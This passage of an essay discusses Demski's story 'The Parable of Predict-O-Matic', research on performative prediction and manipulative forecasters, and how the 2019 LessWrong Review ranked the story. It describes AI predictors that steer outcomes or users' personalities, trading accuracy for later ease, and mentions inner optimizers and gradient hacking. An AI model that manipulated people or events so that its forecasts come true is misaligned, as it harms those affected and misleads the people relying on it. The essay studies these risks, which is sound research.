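The guarantee has gaps. Forecasts for the actions not taken may still be somewhat inaccurate, unless the decision-maker is willing to choose at random among the acceptable options. And if an action isn't described in enough detail, a forecast can influence how it is carried out. Hudson imagines a professor who asks about lunch at several restaurants without specifying the dishes. A forecast about one restaurant could influence what the professor orders there.

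The most serious gap is that the proof assumes every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If they don't, the incentive Demski described can return. Suppose one forecaster knows that B is certain to fail, while the other gives it a 60% chance of success. Both know that A has a 50% chance. The decision-maker averages their forecasts, which is safe when both forecasters are fully informed. If both are honest, the averages are 50% for A and 30% for B, the decision-maker takes A, and neither forecaster has an advantage. But if the better-informed one claims that A has only a 5% chance, A's average falls to 27.5% and the decision-maker takes B. When B fails, the better-informed forecaster has no error and the other has a squared error of 0.36. As in the prediction market, rewarding forecasters for the difference gives them a reason to bring about outcomes that others don't foresee. Hudson names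 unequal information as a subject for further theoretical work.

Hudson tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly initialized neural network supplied the true probabilities. Training deliberately took into account how each forecast changed the decision, which made manipulation easy to learn. A model trained without competition became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took. Its accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all the actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving.

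A second experiment began with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson produced two differing forecasts from it by randomly switching off parts of the network. Zero-sum training between the two forecasts removed more of the manipulation, and removed it faster, than training that ignored the forecast's effect on the decision. This is some evidence that the method tolerates disagreement, but random disagreement is a weaker test than giving one forecaster lasting knowledge that the other lacks.

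### Making later questions easier

In the calculations so far, a forecast affects the event it predicts. Krueger and colleagues had earlier tested whether learning algorithms would give up accuracy now to make later predictions easier. In their simplest test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess is zero for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it later.

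Ordinary gradient training passed the test, which is consistent with Demski's credit argument. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to guess high got easier questions afterwards, so they tended to survive and be copied. Failures became more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

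Another test showed that a myopic objective can still produce behaviour that isn't myopic. It used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gives a higher immediate payoff, while cooperating raises the payoff in the next round. The designers rewarded only the immediate payoff, so a myopic learner should defect. Population-based training again often produced cooperation. More surprisingly, so did Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, without any outer loop. In three of five runs it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when payoffs were higher, and this led it to overestimate the value of cooperating.

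Krueger and colleagues proposed rotating the learners among several copies of the environment, so a learner that made later questions easier would help a competitor. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests, but it didn't work in their simulated news recommender. There, population-based training caused extra changes in users only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a weak system could pass a test that a stronger version would fail.

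This research developed largely independently of Demski's story. Neither Krueger and colleagues nor Hudson cites it. Oesterheld and colleagues cite *Partial Agency* when discussing how to train a forecaster as though its forecasts had no effect. Both Hudson and Oesterheld's group draw mainly on a 2017 paper about oracles by Armstrong and O'Rorke and on the 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues that introduced the term "performative prediction", meaning prediction that affects the outcome it predicts.

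A large technical field has grown from the 2020 paper, with a somewhat different purpose. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. This isn't enough for someone relying on an oracle, because the forecaster that calls a petrol shortage impossible has the lowest possible error on the data it brings about.

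Applying any of these remedies also requires knowing whether the forecasts affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes to detect this by intervention testing. In its model, for example, a loan applicant's chance of becoming insolvent can depend on both the applicant and the prediction they receive. If similar applicants have always received the same prediction, a lender can't separate the two effects using past records.

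## How the 2019 Review judged the story

LessWrong's users ranked the story third among 116 posts from 2019 in the January 2021 vote that ended the 2019 Review. The organisers wrote in *The LessWrong 2019 Review*, their December 2020 announcement, that they wanted to check which posts still held up after a year, once the news and excitement of the day had faded. They also hoped to give authors better rewards and feedback, choose essays for a book, and establish which posts the community as a whole considered most important.

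Users who had registered before 2019 could nominate posts in the first two weeks of December. For the next four weeks anyone could publish reviews of posts with at least two nominations, and voting opened on 12 January. Each voter had 500 points to spread over the posts. The organisers used quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for or against a post takes more points than the one before, so a strong vote on one post leaves far fewer points for the others. In the previous year's vote, one user spent 465 of their 500 points to give a single post a score of −30. Voters could instead mark posts "No", "Neutral", "Good", "Important" or "Crucial", and the site would convert the marks into points.

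Eighty-eight people voted, 61 of whom had at least 1,000 karma, the reputation score that users earn when others upvote their writing. The organisers ranked the posts separately by these 61 users' votes and relied mainly on that ranking, in which the story came third. "What failure looks like", Paul Christiano's essay on how AI could go badly wrong, came first. The introduction to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the work on inner optimizers by Hubinger and colleagues, came second. Another of Demski's posts, "Selection vs Control", tied for eleventh.

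### What third place measures

The announcement suggested that reviewers consider, among other things, whether a post had been useful and whether its reasoning was sound. Voters had to combine all of this into one score, and none of the five marks on the ballot meant "true". A commenter asked whether the score was supposed to show that people agreed with a post, that it would advance knowledge if people read it today, or that it had already proved useful. One of the organisers pointed to the list of questions for reviewers, and someone replied that the list was good but somewhat buried in the announcement.

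The organisers already knew about this problem. In *Reviewing the Review*, a February 2020 discussion of the first year's vote, a voter explained marking down an essay partly because of its author's behaviour. One of the organisers then said they hoped to separate truth, usefulness and reputation the next time, but the 2019 ballot still used a single scale. Votes on Demski's story are more ambiguous than usual because its characters disagree and Demski endorses none of them. Voters could have marked it "Crucial" whether or not they thought the mathematician was right.

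The exact position also depends partly on chance. *2018 Review*, the organisers' report on the previous vote, gives a median of 17 voters per post and estimates that moderately strong votes from two or three people could move a post about ten places. The organisers thought posts at the very top were very unlikely to have finished much differently. The 2019 ranking probably has a similar margin of error, since the number of high-karma voters rose only from 59 to 61, while the number of posts rose from 75 to 116. Third place isn't meaningfully different from fifth, but the story was clearly one of the voters' favourites.

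The story's karma suggests that it was also popular before those votes were counted. The organisers reported little correlation between karma and votes in either year, and took this as a sign that the Review was adding information. They slightly understated the correlation for the first year. A commenter who analysed the 2018 data found a correlation of 0.355, or 0.425 without one essay that had lost votes because of its author. Even at the higher figure, karma accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in votes, so the organisers' broader point still holds.

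The posts from October 2019 show both patterns. The story has the most karma of that month's posts, 367 points, in the archive of GreaterWrong (2019), an alternative site for reading LessWrong. A summary of a book on psychotherapy is second with 339 points and came seventh in the vote. The third post, with 221, is a debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and other well-known AI researchers on whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power. It came last in the vote, without a single positive score. A reviewer had accepted that the debate was historically important but thought it hadn't changed many minds or clarified much. In another GreaterWrong listing, a post about ignoring one's emotions has slightly more karma than the story, but that post tied for about 48th in the vote. However, karma keeps accumulating, and the Review sends readers to the posts that do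 well, so these totals can't show exactly how popular the story was when voting began.

It is unclear how well the voters could judge arguments about machine learning. Users earn karma by writing things that other users like, so karma doesn't measure expertise in AI. In *Weighted Voting Delenda Est*, a 2021 dispute over giving high-karma users more say, a defender of the practice conceded that it was a strong bet on the site's culture being healthy, but thought the bet was going fairly well. After the 2019 results came out, two voters said they had left many alignment posts unscored, one because they didn't feel able to evaluate them and the other because it would have taken too much work. This doesn't seem to have distorted the ranking, because another user found that AI posts got about as many votes as other posts and that ranking everything by average score gave almost the same order.

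Specialists might still have ranked the posts differently. For 2018, the organisers had also published results that counted only the votes of members of the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for alignment research. In that count, a technical post on whether the smallest circuit for a task can contain an inner optimizer rose into the top ten. One voter who had skipped many alignment posts proposed the same count for 2019, thinking that others might have skipped them too.

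Even a vote of specialists would have had critics. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an academic AI safety group, argued in *Reviewing the Review* that the Alignment Forum mostly represented one approach to the subject. By this researcher's count, only two people at CHAI and one each at OpenAI and DeepMind really took part. The researcher thought each camp's ratings of the other's work would therefore be poor evidence of which work was useful, and that newcomers might believe them anyway. Another commenter saw nothing wrong with a community recommending what it found valuable by its own standards. Both points seem right in the story's case. Demski wrote for this community, and its vote is good evidence that the story mattered there, but not of what researchers elsewhere thought of it or whether a trained predictor would behave as any of the characters expected.

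A low rank also doesn't show that readers examined an argument and rejected it. "Thoughts on Human Models", which argues that it may be safer to build AI systems that don't model people, tied for 76th. One admirer considered it among the five or so most important AI safety posts of the previous five years, but regretted not having written a review. Readers debated the post at length only in the comments on the announcement of the results, where one of its authors realized that it had probably never conveyed the real reason for their view.

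### Fiddler's objection to the ending

GreaterWrong lists two reviews of the story. In one, a user called fiddler praises it as a concrete example of how a powerful AI that seems benign can still be hard to make safe. Fiddler likes its detailed attention to how optimization works, and thinks it makes a compelling case that serious safety research has to come before any further AI development.

The story supports the first of these judgements better than the last. If a machine that only answers questions could go wrong in several plausible ways, even a design that looks harmless needs careful examination. But a story can't show how likely any of those failures is, and a case for holding back all further development would depend on that likelihood. Holding back development is also a stronger message than Demski claimed for the story, since he was mainly trying to understand how such a machine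 would behave.

Fiddler objects to part 9, where the machine consciously influences people's personalities and accepts less accurate predictions in the short term to do so. Fiddler thinks this contradicts the point of the rest of the story, and would have disliked it much less if Demski had presented the influence as a strategy for maximizing accuracy.

Demski's explanation of the ending answers part of this. If none of the characters got it right, we should expect the ending to conflict with what they say, and an inner optimizer might give up some accuracy for a goal of its own. But it is hard to explain how such a machine could survive training. By Demski's credit argument, its tendency to manipulate people should fade unless the same part of the network also receives the later rewards, or the machine uses gradient hacking. The ending is therefore coherent, but it requires a much more capable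 and unusual machine than the accidental drift towards self-fulfilling forecasts does.

In Fiddler's alternative, the machine would give up accuracy now to make people easier to forecast later. The credit argument also counts against this, at least under the kind of training Demski describes. The change would make the machine's motive easier to understand, but it would fit better in a story about reinforcement learning.

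### Prizes and the book

Fiddler also reviewed Scott Alexander's review of *The Secret of Our Success*, one of the two posts that tied for fourth, just behind Demski's story. The book argues that humans have thrived more through inherited culture than through individual intelligence. Fiddler objected that the post consisted mostly of cherry-picked anecdotes, some of which didn't check out. Nobody rebutted this. When one of the organisers asked around, a few people said they agreed with some of the criticism but had voted for the post anyway because it gave them an important way of looking at the world. Voters could easily have treated Demski's story the same way.

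The organisers had promised $2,000 in prizes for the best posts and up to $2,000 for reviewers. They paid out about a year after the Review and chose the winning authors mainly by the vote, so Demski was probably among them. They made a point of rewarding reviewers who had checked factual claims, because only two or three reviews included an attempt. They acknowledged that such checks aren't quite the right approach to philosophy and theory, which make up much of what LessWrong publishes. Demski's story, for example, has few facts to look up, and testing its characters' claims takes proofs or experiments that nobody could be expected to produce in a month of reviewing.

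The book came out at the end of 2021 as *The Engines of Cognition*, a set of four small volumes called *Trust*, *Modularity*, *Incentives* and *Failure*. LessWrong describes it as a collection of over 50 of the best essays from 2019, as determined by the Review. Demski's essay "The Credit Assignment Problem" tied for 52nd place and was included, so "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", which came third, almost certainly was too. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, a page called LeastWrong now collects the top 50 posts from each annual Review and sorts them by subject.

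The computer scientist William Gasarch (2022), in *Review of The Engines of Cognition*, recommended the set and rated 28 of its 59 essays excellent. He didn't mention Predict-O-Matic, but he complained that the essays on AI in general discussed ideas at length when their authors should have tried them out and reported what happened. He found good ideas in "The Credit Assignment Problem" but rated it "meh" because it went off topic and was too long. He had made the same complaint about AI essays when he reviewed the previous LessWrong collection, and commenters had told him that building AI systems is very hard. He also wondered whether the fault might be his, since he was impatient and from outside the field.

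The complaint is only partly fair to a story like Demski's. Researchers don't need a powerful oracle to test whether a small learning algorithm will sacrifice accuracy now for easier questions later, and Krueger and colleagues were already running such tests in 2020. But to design those tests, they first had to work out which kinds of influence to look for and which training methods might reward them. The characters in the story spend most of their time arguing about the same things.
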